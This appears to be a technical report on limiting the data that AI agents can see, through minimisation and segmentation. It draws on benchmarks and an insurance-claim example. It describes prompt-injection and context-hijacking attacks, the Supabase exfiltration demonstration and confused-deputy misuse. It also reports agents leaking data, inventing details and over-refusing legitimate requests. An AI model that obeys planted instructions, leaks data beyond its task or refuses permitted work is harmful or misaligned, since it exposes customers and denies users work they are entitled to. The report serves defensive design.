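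The search cannot protect anyone by itself, because it has to send the model the full message to find out what a good reply looks like. In practice, something has to predict the minimum before the message is sent. When Zhou and colleagues used the models to predict it, the models mostly shared more than the search had shown to be necessary. They often generalised details that they could have removed, even though the instructions ranked removal as more private. On the legal questions, the search removed 401 of 402 details for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1's own predictions removed none and generalised 380. GPT-5 did much better and removed 348. The search does not always find the true minimum either, because the models' predictions sometimes hid more than the search result and still led to a useful reply.

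### Why agents make the question harder

An agent has to decide what data to fetch before seeing it, whereas minimising a chatbot message only requires deciding what to remove from data already there. In conventional software, a programmer lists the fields each function reads. A request such as "Please settle this claim" contains no such list, so the agent has to infer one. Kochar and colleagues call this the semantic boundary problem. They also point out that an agent's exact needs may be unknown when it starts, which makes it hard to grant narrow permissions without repeatedly interrupting the user.

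The data an agent needs can grow or shrink during a task. If the customer mentions that the house had been empty for two months, the agent has to check whether the policy covers unoccupied homes, which nobody could have predicted from the words "burst pipe". If the policy does not cover them, there will be no payment and the agent no longer needs the bank account number. An agent that fetched all five fields at the start would have read that number unnecessarily. Anything it fetches stays in its context and can influence later steps.

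In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fetch more data than a task needs. They wrote 1,182 test cases with invented records and decided in advance what data each task required. An item counted as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, and a task could have more than one valid minimum. The tests involved no attacks, and a narrow request was always enough to complete the task. All ten agents still fetched sensitive data outside the minimum, at rates from 6.8% of cases (Llama 3.2 3B) to 52.0% (Claude Sonnet 4).

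Agents also choose between sources. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacySkills*, gave five open-weight models 55 tasks that each lacked one piece of personal information. The agent could ask the user, look at a public source or open a confidential account that also contained unrelated details. All three supplied the same value. The agents opened the confidential account in 30% of successful runs, and in 45% when the user was unavailable, even though the public source was still available. Telling them to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the 30% rate by about one percentage point. Labelling each source's intrusiveness lowered it by seven points, and doing both lowered it by 15. The instruction seems to have made little difference unless the sources were labelled.

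Agents also tend to pass on more data than a task needs. In a small test in *ToolMinimize* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included unnecessary personal details in more than 80% of tool calls, and in half or fewer when told to protect privacy. Most of the models in these studies are well behind current ones, but greater capability may not fix the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the agents that completed more tasks also tended to fetch more data than they needed.

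### Whether more context gives better work

Some of the organisations that the ICO consulted favour giving agents wide access from the start, because context helps an agent perform better and personalise its results. They have a point, since a human claims handler who looked through the file might notice that the customer is deaf and ask the plumber to text instead of phoning. An agent that sees only five fields cannot do this. Under Zhang and colleagues' test, the hearing loss would also count as unnecessary, because the agent can settle the claim correctly without it.

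For routine tasks, however, reading more seems to bring little benefit. GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of Zhang and colleagues' tasks and fetched too much in 20.6% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 86.5% and fetched too much in 52.0%. The comparison between different models is rough, but the extra reading evidently was not necessary for a high score. The harder part of the objection remains unresolved, because agents earn no credit on the benchmark for noticing something helpful that nobody asked for.

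The insurer could accommodate the deaf customer by adding a field for contact needs to the list for every claim. The agent would then see the useful fact without the rest of the medical notes, and the requirement that data be adequate supports this. The insurer will miss some fields, but it can add them as complaints come in, whereas it cannot take back leaked data. Some of the ICO's contributors suggested a similar compromise, in which people give an agent access to more information once it has proved that it works properly.

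### The burst pipe and a suspected fraud

The five values for the burst-pipe claim mostly pass the removal test. The agent cannot find the policy without the policy number, calculate the payment without the type of cover and the excess, or pay without the bank account number. It is less clear whether the agent needs the name. If the payment and email tools could look up the name and account number from the policy number, the agent would need only three values. The minimum therefore depends on the tools as well as the task. With the insurer's present tools, the agent needs five of the four million values it can access.

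Suppose the bank account on the claim has already received payments for eight other customers. This could be fraud, and the agent can't investigate it from one customer's record. For each of the eight, it needs the policy number and the earlier claim's date, cause, amount and repair firm, which makes 40 values in total. One customer's full record also has 40 values, and that was far too much for the simple claim, so a fixed limit on the number of values would treat the two cases alike.

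Six of the eight may turn out to be tenants whose letting agency collects their payments. In hindsight, their records contributed nothing to a case against anyone, but the AI agent had to see them to rule the tenants out. Necessity therefore has to depend on what was known at the time of the request. Unlike an investigator, Zhang and colleagues could fix each minimum in advance because they had written the cases and knew the answers.

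Finding the eight customers also requires comparing the account with those of all 100,000. The database can do this and return only the matches, which keeps the agent's exposure small. Legally, the comparison still processes everyone's data. The insurer must state fraud detection as a purpose separate from settling claims, and the ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing.

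The insurer also has to decide who can move a case from one purpose to the other. If the agent can do so whenever it detects signs of fraud, an attacker can write an email that contains such signs and asks the agent to check the whole street. The agent can still request more data, but it should not decide whether it needs that data. The insurer should instead require evidence from outside the email, such as the database match, or approval from a member of staff before the case moves.

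## Techniques that reduce the data an agent sees, and their test results

An insurer's agent needs only five of a customer's 40 values to handle a burst-pipe claim, so the insurer has to keep the other 35 away from the agent, or at least stop the agent from passing them on. The simplest method is to tell the agent to use as little data as possible. Other methods add software that acts before the agent starts, before a remote model sees the screen, or before the agent sends a message.

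### Telling the agent to use less

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task came with an invented chat, email or set of notes that mixed information the agent needed with sensitive details it did not need. A language model checked everything the agent typed and counted a leak if any of those details appeared. Every agent could read the whole text from the start, so the benchmark measures only what agents pass on.

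In one task, a user wanted a forum post asking for advice about a son's health without revealing anything that could identify the family. The agent pasted in the parents' chat, including their names and the mother's employer.

The agents ran once with ordinary instructions and once with a privacy instruction, which listed kinds of sensitive data and included worked examples.

| Model | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, privacy instruction | Completed, ordinary | Completed, privacy instruction |
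|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The instruction reduced leaks for every model, but agents completed slightly fewer tasks, mostly because they began refusing harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from forum posts. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 post-writing tasks before the instruction and in 18 after it. In the other 150 tasks, the number of tasks with a leak fell only from 73 to 55. One of the worked examples was a forum post, so the agents may have imitated the example more than they applied the rule. Messages sent through the shop's contact form, the benchmark's closest match to the insurer's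 emails, leaked data in 22 of 42 tasks before the instruction and 16 after it.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried two filters on GPT-4o. Using a separate model call to remove irrelevant details before the task cut leaks to 14.2%, and checking the output cut them to 14.6%. Both filters reduced leaks less than the instruction did. Models' answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict how they handled data in the tasks. GPT-4o mini gave the right answer 89% of the time when asked whether it could share the irrelevant details, but withheld them in only 54% of the tasks. GPT-4o had a similar gap, and the other models had little or none.

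Newer models can submit almost no unneeded data on one form and a lot on another. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on simulated websites with invented records. Disclosure scores ran from 0 to 100, based on how many kinds of unneeded data the agent submitted and how sensitive they were. With a neutrally worded form for returning a product, all six models scored below 3. When the form suggested that extra details would help, Sonnet 4.6's score rose to 92 and GPT-5.4's to 86. Three models stayed at zero, but one of them completed only one of its ten runs and another only two. On a medical form, even neutral wording produced scores from 31 to 77.

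The insurer's agent might forward a customer's email to the plumbing firm even though the email mentions recent heart surgery. With a privacy instruction, the agent would more often send only the address, the phone number and the fact that a pipe has burst. The instruction is worth adding because it takes only a paragraph of text, but the insurer still depends on the agent's judgement every time.

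### Selecting data before the agent meets an outsider

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) proposed an early design in *AirGapAgent*, in which a separate model that outsiders cannot talk to chooses the data the agent sees. They meant it to stop an attack they called context hijacking, in which an outsider invents a situation that would justify disclosure. In their example, an agent booking a restaurant table is told that aliens have invaded and want to know the user's age, and one agent given this message concluded that revealing the age was a small concession for saving the Earth.

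The design has four steps:

1. The user describes the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. A minimiser, which is a language model with its own prompt, goes through the user's data field by field and copies out only what the task justifies sharing.
3. A second model talks to the outsider and sees only the copied fields.
4. If the outsider asks for something else, the software can refer the request to the user.

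Bagdasarian and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the design, the prompts and the names of the fields but not their values, and could ask one question. They tested the design on 20 invented people with 26 fields each, in eight tasks such as booking a table or answering a doctor's questions. The results below come from the 20 fields and six tasks where it was clearest what should stay private.

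| Model | Private data protected under attack, ordinary agent | With minimiser | Needed data shared without attack, ordinary agent | With minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |

The minimiser helped a great deal because the second model cannot reveal data it does not have. The minimiser adds two prompts per task and makes the agent somewhat less useful, since it sometimes withholds data that the task needs. Gemini Ultra's lead is partly an artefact, because Gemini Ultra also wrote the answer key. The key contained some odd judgements, such as treating a job applicant's holiday preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter. Gemini Ultra protected 84.2% of private data under attack when tested on the full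 set of fields and tasks, with free-text answers instead of multiple choice.

The minimiser never receives the outsider's messages, so the outsider cannot manipulate it directly, but it still makes mistakes. In tasks where the user's age was not needed, it included it half the time. The minimiser also needs a precise description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the general area, such as health care or recommendations, the share of private fields it withheld fell from 90% to 57%.

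Removing a field does not always remove the information. The minimiser withheld gender in 73% of the cases where it was private, but the second model declined to state it in only 39%. That model could often guess gender from a name or an email address. The test counted any answer except a refusal as a failure, so some of those guesses may have been wrong.

For the burst-pipe claim, a perfect minimiser would cut the agent's data from 40 values to five. If the plumbing firm's booking assistant then claimed to need the customer's medical history for safety reasons, the agent would have none to share. It could still share the bank account number, which is one of the five, unless the insurer ran the minimiser again for the booking alone.

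The design also relies on a trusted user, which the insurer lacks because its tasks arrive in emails from outsiders. The insurer would have to supply its own description of each task to the minimiser, perhaps by choosing "burst pipe" from a fixed list of claim types. It might then not need a model to select the fields, since a fixed rule in the database could withhold the other columns.

### Trimming the screen before a remote model sees it

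Some agents operate software through its screen, as a person would. At each step, they send a remote model an accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen originally provided for screen readers. The tree lists every button, heading and piece of text on display, including anything unrelated to the task, such as a message from a colleague.

In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a program that runs on the user's device and trims the tree before it is sent to a remote server. They assume the server does its job properly but keeps and studies whatever it receives. The design does not address planted instructions or malware on the device.

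The program gives each element two scores from 0 to 10, one for its sensitivity (s) and one for how necessary it is to the current task (n). It then applies a fixed rule:

- If n is below 1, it removes the element.
- If n is at least 1 and s is at least 5, it keeps the element but replaces the sensitive value with a placeholder.
- Otherwise it keeps the element unchanged.

A small neural network produces the scores. During training, Yu and colleagues multiplied each error in n by 1 + (s/10)(1 − n/10), using the correct values of s and n. A mistake about a login code that the task does not need (s = 10, n = 0) counts twice as much as the same mistake about a harmless heading (s = 0). Training thus puts the most weight on avoiding errors that would expose a secret for no benefit.

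The test used 150 screens from simulated shopping, forum and email sites, with invented secrets such as login codes and private messages inserted. The screens were paired with 27 types of task, and 662 of the resulting combinations were used for testing. The program kept about 12% of the elements, including 94.9% of those that mattered to the task and 99.3% of the important buttons and input boxes. Leakage, weighted by sensitivity and length, fell to 10.1% of what the full screen would have disclosed.

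General-purpose language models did this job worse when Yu and colleagues prompted them to produce the same two scores. Their leakage ranged from 19% to 31%. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, leaked the most, as it kept more data overall, including data the task did not need. The specialised program leaked more on the forum (13.5%) than on email (1.9%) or shopping (0.9%). Forum posts mix public discussion with personal details, so it is harder to tell which parts are private.

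These figures measure which elements survived, not whether an agent could then finish its task. An element counts as preserved even if a placeholder has replaced its value. This is fine for a button with somebody's name on it, but not for a login code that the agent has to type in. Yu and colleagues give no timings, but the program should be fairly quick because it does not call a language model.

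Suppose the insurer's agent works through the screen of its claims software. Without trimming, the remote model receives the customer's full record, a colleague's message in the sidebar and an alert about somebody else's claim. Trimming would leave only the type of cover, the excess, the payment button and a placeholder for the bank account number. The payment would then go through only if software on the insurer's side replaced the placeholder with the real number.

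### Rewriting tool calls on the way out

A checker between an agent and its tools can limit the data a tool receives, even if the agent has read too much. The software in *ToolMinimize* intercepts each tool call before it runs. If a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, the agent might send the weather service the hospital's name and street address. The checker changes the location to "New York, NY", which is all the service needs.

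It works in four stages. First it looks for sensitive details, including indirect ones such as the name of a hospital. It then scores the call, works out which details the tool needs, and rewrites the rest by removing them, making them less specific, inserting a dummy value or shortening them. The score is

privacy cost = Σ S × E × N

The sum runs over every sensitive detail found. S is the detail's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E depends on who receives the detail, and ranges from 0.2 for software on the user's own device to 1 for an outside firm without a contract. For an outside firm under contract, E is 0.8. N is 0 if the tool needs the field that contains the detail and 1 otherwise.

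Suppose the insurer's agent sends its contracted plumbing firm an address, a phone number, a bank account number and a medical note. The booking needs the address and phone number, so they add nothing to the cost. Financial and health data both have a sensitivity of 4, so the cost is 0.8 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4. The rewritten call contains only the address and phone number, so its cost is zero.

The threat model covers tool operators who provide the service honestly but keep or resell the data, and anyone watching the traffic. It excludes prompt injection. The developers wrote 90 scenarios by hand and ran them through three models, which produced 307 tool calls. The average cost fell from 3.95 to 0.40 for GPT-4o, from 5.20 to 0.42 for Claude Sonnet and from 3.05 to 0.57 for Llama 3.3 70B.

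The true reductions are probably smaller, because the score counts only details that the software detects. The software's basic version found 44% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a standard language-processing tool raised this to 74% and took another 26 milliseconds. The checker also needlessly rewrote two of 20 harmless calls.

All 307 rewritten calls kept a valid format and the fields marked as necessary, but a valid call can still be useless. When the developers ran 20 scenarios against mock tools, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map searches that failed because the checker had removed a needed address. On 50 scenarios in the style of another benchmark, only 60% of the rewritten calls passed the validity check.

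The plumber's booking could fail in the same way as the map searches, because the home address is both sensitive and essential. If the booking software does not mark the address as necessary, the checker may reduce it to a town, and the plumber will not know which house to visit. The developers estimate that marking the necessary fields takes five to 15 minutes per tool, which seems like little work to avoid this.

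Emails are harder to minimise because no tool can send one without a body, so the basic checker treats the whole body as necessary and leaves it alone. An optional extra step uses GPT-4o to judge whether the task requires each sensitive detail in the text. This step increased the reduction in cost from 81–92% to 85–96%, depending on the model. The basic check takes 1.77 milliseconds for a typical call, while the extra step takes about 800 milliseconds. The extra step also sends the sensitive details to GPT-4o, so the insurer would have to trust whoever runs that model.

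Kochar and colleagues suggest running such checks on traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. In their audit of 22 technology and AI companies, 16 used the protocol in their own products. Software called an interceptor can inspect or change the protocol's traffic, so a company could apply one set of rules to many tools.

### Deleting, generalising or replacing a value

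Software can also replace a sensitive value with a pseudonym instead of deleting it (redaction) or generalising it. Under the GDPR, pseudonymisation means nobody can link the data to a person without additional information, which the organisation keeps separately. The insurer could call a customer "Customer 7" in everything the agent reads, and let the payment tool look up the real name and account.

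*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently, to mean a plausible false detail. Suppose the customer has to move the plumber's visit because of chemotherapy that day, and the agent's first draft gives that reason. Deletion removes the reason, so the message only asks for another date. Generalisation changes it to a medical appointment. A false detail replaces it with a work trip.

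The test compared the three strategies, along with no protection, in 792 invented scenarios and seven models. In each conversation, a model playing the recipient sent a message, read the agent's reply and asked two natural follow-up questions, without trying to extract secrets. Another model then read the whole conversation and tried to guess the private detail, scoring 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 for the right category. The combined score is (1 − leakage) × usefulness, where usefulness reflects whether the message achieved its purpose and satisfied the recipient.

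| Strategy | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up questions | How natural the replies seemed (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.694 | 6.2 points | 4.40 |
| Deletion | 0.730 | 8.3 points | 3.64 |
| Generalisation | 0.664 | 11.8 points | 3.41 |
| False detail | 0.764 | 3.9 points | 4.35 |

Vague replies seem to have invited questions, and the agents disclosed more information as they answered. A test of single messages would miss this problem. Lahjouji and Colaco make a similar point about older privacy methods, which assumed that data would be released once, whereas an agent discloses it over many steps.

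Generalisation reduced leakage in all seven models, but its combined score fell below that of no protection because it made the replies less useful. Deletion leaked the least in every model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, leakage was 0.40 without protection, 0.29 with generalisation, 0.22 with false details and 0.16 with deletion. False details had the highest combined score because they preserved almost all of the usefulness, so deletion is better for an organisation that cares more about secrecy than about a smooth conversation. The result applies to messages read by people, who can become suspicious when they receive a city instead of a street. It does not apply to ordinary software, such as a weather service.

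Xiao and colleagues respond to the objection that false details are lies by arguing that they are a form of disclosure management. People often keep the true reason for an absence to themselves, and a manager needs to know only when someone will be away. Xiao and colleagues limit the method to facts about the user and exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings where the recipient needs the truth.

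The paper's example goes beyond that limit. Someone asks their partner about a colleague, James Peterson, who has been disciplined for leaking confidential information. The agent replies that the culprit was "Michael Torres" and invents a milder incident. This false statement about other people could harm a real Michael Torres if the firm employs one.

The insurer should probably avoid false details. A plumber who thinks the customer is travelling might ask a neighbour for the keys, and an insurer that invents facts in its correspondence will struggle to defend its records in a dispute. Asking for another date without giving a reason is honest and tells the plumber enough.

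### When the agent can still fetch what is missing

Minimisation can fail if the agent can still reach the data that was left out. Cheong and colleagues gave agents a short summary that contained everything a task required except one field, such as an order number. A website's form asked for that field, which the agents could find in more sensitive records that the user had not offered. The attacker was the website's operator, who controlled the form and its wording but planted no hidden instructions.

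Across three agent frameworks and various models, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. Agents that searched for a missing field often read other private data as well, then entered some of it in optional boxes. On the product-return task, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing extra when the summary was complete, but scored 58 out of 100 when one field was missing.

The agents did not always search for missing data. When a job application lacked an email address, Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini models made one up in every run, which protected the applicant's privacy but ruined the application. Completing the summary did not always reduce disclosure. Several models disclosed more on a travel booking when they had every required field.

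When the agents were told exactly which sources they could use and to leave other fields blank, they completed only 30% of tasks, and 77% of those still involved some disclosure. Cheong and colleagues had more success with a check just before submission that compares each field with what the task permits and removes anything not permitted. It eliminated over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering task success any further.

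Suppose the insurer gives its agent only the five values for the burst-pipe claim, but the plumbing firm's form also requires the policy's start date. The agent opens the full record to find it, sees the medical notes, and mentions the heart surgery in a box for anything that might help the plumber prepare. A check before submission would leave the date and remove the surgery, but all 40 values would already be in the agent's context. The insurer can keep them out only by removing the agent's access to the full record.

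## Segmentation: dividing data so that an agent reaches only one part

Segmentation divides data, or the systems and agents that handle it, so that access to one part does not give access to the others. It reduces an agent's reach (what it could read), whereas minimisation reduces its exposure (what it reads). The insurer's claims agent has a reach of four million values.

### Networks, datasets and agents

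Network segmentation separates machines. It could stop the claims agent's server from connecting to the payroll system, but it cannot restrict the agent to part of the customer table, because all 100,000 records are on one database server and network segmentation can only allow or block the connection to it. Dataset segmentation works inside the database and controls which records and fields each login can read. Agent segmentation gives different jobs to different agents, each with its own credentials, context and memory. If one agent reads email and another makes payments, an attacker who fools the first with a planted instruction does not immediately gain control of payments.

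The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, separating roles such as reading and acting, and putting high-risk agents in separate domains. They also call for strict controls on handoffs between agents, where limits can be lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one such failure. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains text that asks for a payment, and the agent forwards this request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment service accepts the request because the finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so using two separate agents does not prevent the payment.

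### Rules on rows, columns and purposes

Most business databases can enforce dataset segmentation themselves. In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "claims agent", and assigns logins to that role. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, write a role's permissions as a set of triples, each of which names a table, a column and an operation. If Πᵣ is the set for role r, and Perm(Y) is the set of triples that a query Y uses, the role may run the query only if

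Perm(Y) ⊆ Πᵣ

The insurer's claims role might include (customers, bank account, read) but not (customers, medical notes, read). A query for all 40 columns would then fail, and the agent would have to query only the columns it may read.

These triples do not limit which customers the agent can look up. To limit that, the administrator attaches a condition such as "segment = 7" to the table's rows, and the database applies it to every query from the role. An agent that searches by surname then gets only the matching customers in segment 7. The database enforces the condition independently of the model, so an email that manipulates the model does not change which rows the agent can reach.

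But filtering can mislead an agent. Fei and Yang point out that some databases reject a forbidden query with an error, while others suppress the results without warning. If the insurer's agent searches for other customers with the same bank account and gets an empty list, it may report that there are none, even though there are eight in other segments. The insurer should at least tell the agent that it can see only part of the table.

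A fixed role that includes medical notes for injury claims also exposes them during plumbing claims. Purpose-based access control addresses this by tying each access to a declared purpose. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a system that does this for large data warehouses with automatically generated masking views. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, and a masking view hides some of the values. At the insurer, it could work like this:

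1. The claims system opens a task and records its purpose, such as "settle a property claim".
2. The access software checks that this agent may work for that purpose.
3. It runs the agent's query on the view for property claims, which shows the bank account but hides the medical notes.

For an injury claim, the same agent would get a view that includes the notes. The claims system, not the agent, has to set the purpose.

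### Credentials for one task

An agent with a permanent login can open any record in its segment at any time. A task credential narrows this to one job and then expires. For the burst-pipe claim, the process might have four steps:

1. The claims system matches the customer's email to a policy and opens a task.
2. A credential service issues a token, a signed piece of data that other software can verify. The token names the policy, the five fields, the permitted operations and an expiry time.
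3. A gateway holds the token and attaches it to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees it and cannot reveal it.
4. The database checks each request against the token, which stops working when the claim closes.

Zhou and Zhang survey systems that provide different parts of this process. Some tokens let an agent narrow its permissions before passing them to another agent, while cryptography prevents it from widening them. Other systems keep credentials with an intermediary, as in step 3. Deciding which permissions to put in the token is harder. A fixed list works for common types of claim, but some systems choose permissions by comparing them with a description of the task, and so depend on a model's judgement.

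A system can have a correct policy and still issue a credential that is too broad. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service then has no basis for refusing a message to Bob. The insurer's token would likewise have to specify the email address on file, and the mail service would have to check it.

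Limits on quantity can be exceeded when an agent delegates to several others. If the claims agent delegates to two payment agents and each may make one payment, the customer could be paid twice. Zhou and Zhang solve this with a shared record in which an agent reserves the payment before making it, so the second agent has nothing left to reserve.

### The confused deputy

Many agents use one shared account for everyone who gives them instructions. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the HR database asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has HR access for administrative tasks, so it can answer. An agent that does so is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own greater rights for someone who lacks them. In the framework's notation, R is the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, and the problem occurs when

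(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

The remedy is for the agent to act with the user's permissions, so that a request succeeds only if both the user and the agent are allowed to make it. This is straightforward when one of the insurer's employees gives the instructions. When a claim arrives by email, the requester is a customer, who has no right to see anyone else's record. An agent limited to that customer's rights could not look up the neighbours' bank details, whatever instructions the email contained. But the agent may also need internal information that the customer should not see, such as a fraud warning, so the insurer would have to define a separate set of rights for these tasks.

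The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then sends requests that make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions as the trusted agent's, which delays detection.

Their support-ticket scenario shows how similar misuse can spread. An agent sorts customers' tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use it to run account-management functions that should require a new check each time. Poor segmentation then lets the attacker move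 on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

This second case fits the definition of a confused deputy, although the guidance does not use that term for it, because the attacker uses the agent's rights through a component that should have had few rights of its own. The system lacked two controls. Checking every request would have protected the account functions, and running the billing and refund agents in their own isolated environments would have made them harder to reach.

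### The Supabase demonstration

Row-level rules do nothing if the agent's login is exempt from them. In 2025, a team at General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, a database platform that offers software for connecting AI agents to its databases. In the team's scenario, quoted in Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects through a role that bypasses all row-level rules, and it reads text that customers wrote. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains that instructions planted in the database told the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see.

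Supabase objected that the connection does not bypass row-level security, but it acknowledged that the software ran with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible, because a database can enforce row-level security on ordinary roles and still exempt a privileged one. Supabase said nobody had reported a real customer leak of this kind.

Supabase had already added warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow any commands the results contained. This reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data (the live data of a working service). It also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing stolen data into the text field. But the agent could still have read the data and might have sent it out through another tool.

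The insurer cannot follow the main advice, since its claims agent has to pay real customers, but it can give the agent an ordinary role that the row rules apply to. Before launch, somebody should log in as the agent and try to read a record from another segment. This test takes a few minutes and would reveal this mistake.

### Whether models respect permissions unaided

A simpler approach is to tell the model what each user may see and rely on it to refuse everything else. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small or older models that turned questions into database queries. Using a second model call to check each query worked better than asking for the query and the decision on whether to allow it in one call. With the separate check and no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's refusal score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on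 the easier of two question sets and from 0.70 to 0.85 on the harder one. Longer policies made all the systems less reliable.

Fei and Yang added roles to three existing sets of database questions and gave each model the role's permissions in its prompt. They counted a violation when a model wrote a query that the role did not permit, or wrote any query when it should have refused. GPT-5's violation rate was 2.6% on the easiest set, 10.5% on the next and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%. Violations became more common as questions required more joins, which combine data from several tables.

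Hiding the forbidden columns from the model is unreliable, since it reduced violations for several models but raised GPT-5 mini's rate from 12.7% to 26.8% on the middle set. Most of the increase came from cases where the model should have refused but instead wrote a query that would not have answered the question. A database would block any of these queries that used forbidden columns, but it would run those that used only permitted ones, and the user could get a plausible answer to a different question.

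Newer agents also have trouble when they must find out for themselves whether they may read something. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests agents on pairs of office tasks with the same request but different facts in the company's records. In one example, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and may open the recipient's bank record only after confirming that the company has verified the recipient. An agent that opens the policy and the bank record at the same time may correctly refuse to pay an unverified recipient, but it has already read a record it was not allowed to read.

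The best of 11 model configurations passed both versions of a task 59.8% of the time. That figure may be pessimistic, because Zhao and Lin selected the tasks partly using models' results. Reading protected data too early accounted for 78.3% of violations, while wrong decisions after gathering enough evidence accounted for 9.3%. The two Gemini 4 configurations read too early on about a third of unauthorised requests. The GPT-6.2 configurations rarely did this, but they refused 32% to 45% of legitimate requests.

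In a separate experiment, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results. On 12 tasks that involved protected records, all four models' success rates rose, from between 31% and 86% to at least 97%. Instructions like these are easy to add and worth including, but an organisation that can list the checks can often build them into the database, where a model cannot skip them.

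Models also need to be told who is making a request. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source systems for running agents and found that none gave the model a stable user identity or a list of the user's permissions. It then tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 135 pairs of requests where the model should carry out one and refuse the other.

| What the model or software had | Pairs with both answers right |
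|---|---|
| No information about permissions or sources | 5.8% |
| The user's permissions and a verified source for each document | 49% |
| The same information, plus software that blocks every forbidden action | 63% |

Without the information, models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. Even with perfect blocking, 37% of pairs failed because models did not complete the permitted request. When they gave a reason, the most common was that the data was sensitive. Software outside the model can therefore prevent forbidden actions, but it cannot make an overcautious model complete permitted requests.

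### Document search and memory

The insurer's agent also searches old claim letters for similar cases, and a row rule on the customer table does not cover them. To divide the letters in the same way, the search software has to store each letter's permissions with it and exclude forbidden letters before looking for matches. Filtering after the search is easier to add but works badly. If the software finds the 20 most similar letters among 20 equally represented segments and then removes those outside the agent's segment, on average only one remains. The agent can also infer something about the letters it is not allowed to read from the number removed.

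The stored permissions can go out of date. If the insurer restricts a letter in its document system but the search index keeps the old permissions, the agent can still find the letter. The two systems therefore need to synchronise, and for sensitive letters a final check against the document system's own permissions is safer.

An agent's memory needs segmenting too. Lahjouji and Colaco cite attacks in which carefully written requests made an agent reveal memories that included other users' records. The insurer could store each customer's notes separately and have the claims system load only the current customer's notes. However, separate stores make it harder for the agent to learn from experience, such as noticing that one plumbing firm often arrives late.

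### The Chinese Wall rule

Sometimes a user may read either of two records but should not read both. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised a rule for this, known as the Chinese Wall. It groups competing companies into classes. A consultant may start with any bank, but after reading one bank's confidential data may not read another's. The consultant can still read an oil company's data, because it belongs to a different class. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that the rule adds restrictions based on what the user has already read, whereas an ordinary role grants the same access regardless.

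Suppose the burst pipe floods the flat below, and the same insurer covers both households. The households disagree about who should pay, and the downstairs customer's file notes that they would accept half. An agent that has opened the upstairs file should lose access to the downstairs one, and vice versa. The access-control software has to record which files the agent has opened, because the model could forget or ignore this history.

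Brewer and Nash also restricted writing. Without that restriction, the upstairs agent could copy confidential details into a repair report that the downstairs agent is allowed to read. A human consultant cannot forget a file, but the insurer can start a new agent with an empty context and separate memory for the downstairs claim.

### Bounded Agents: permissions that depend on earlier actions

Muruaga applies a similar idea to actions. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send external email, but combining the two can leak data. The Bounded Agents software runs outside the model, keeps a record of each session and checks every proposed action against that record and a list of forbidden combinations. If the list pairs "read confidential data" with "send outside", an agent that has done the first can no longer do the second in that session.

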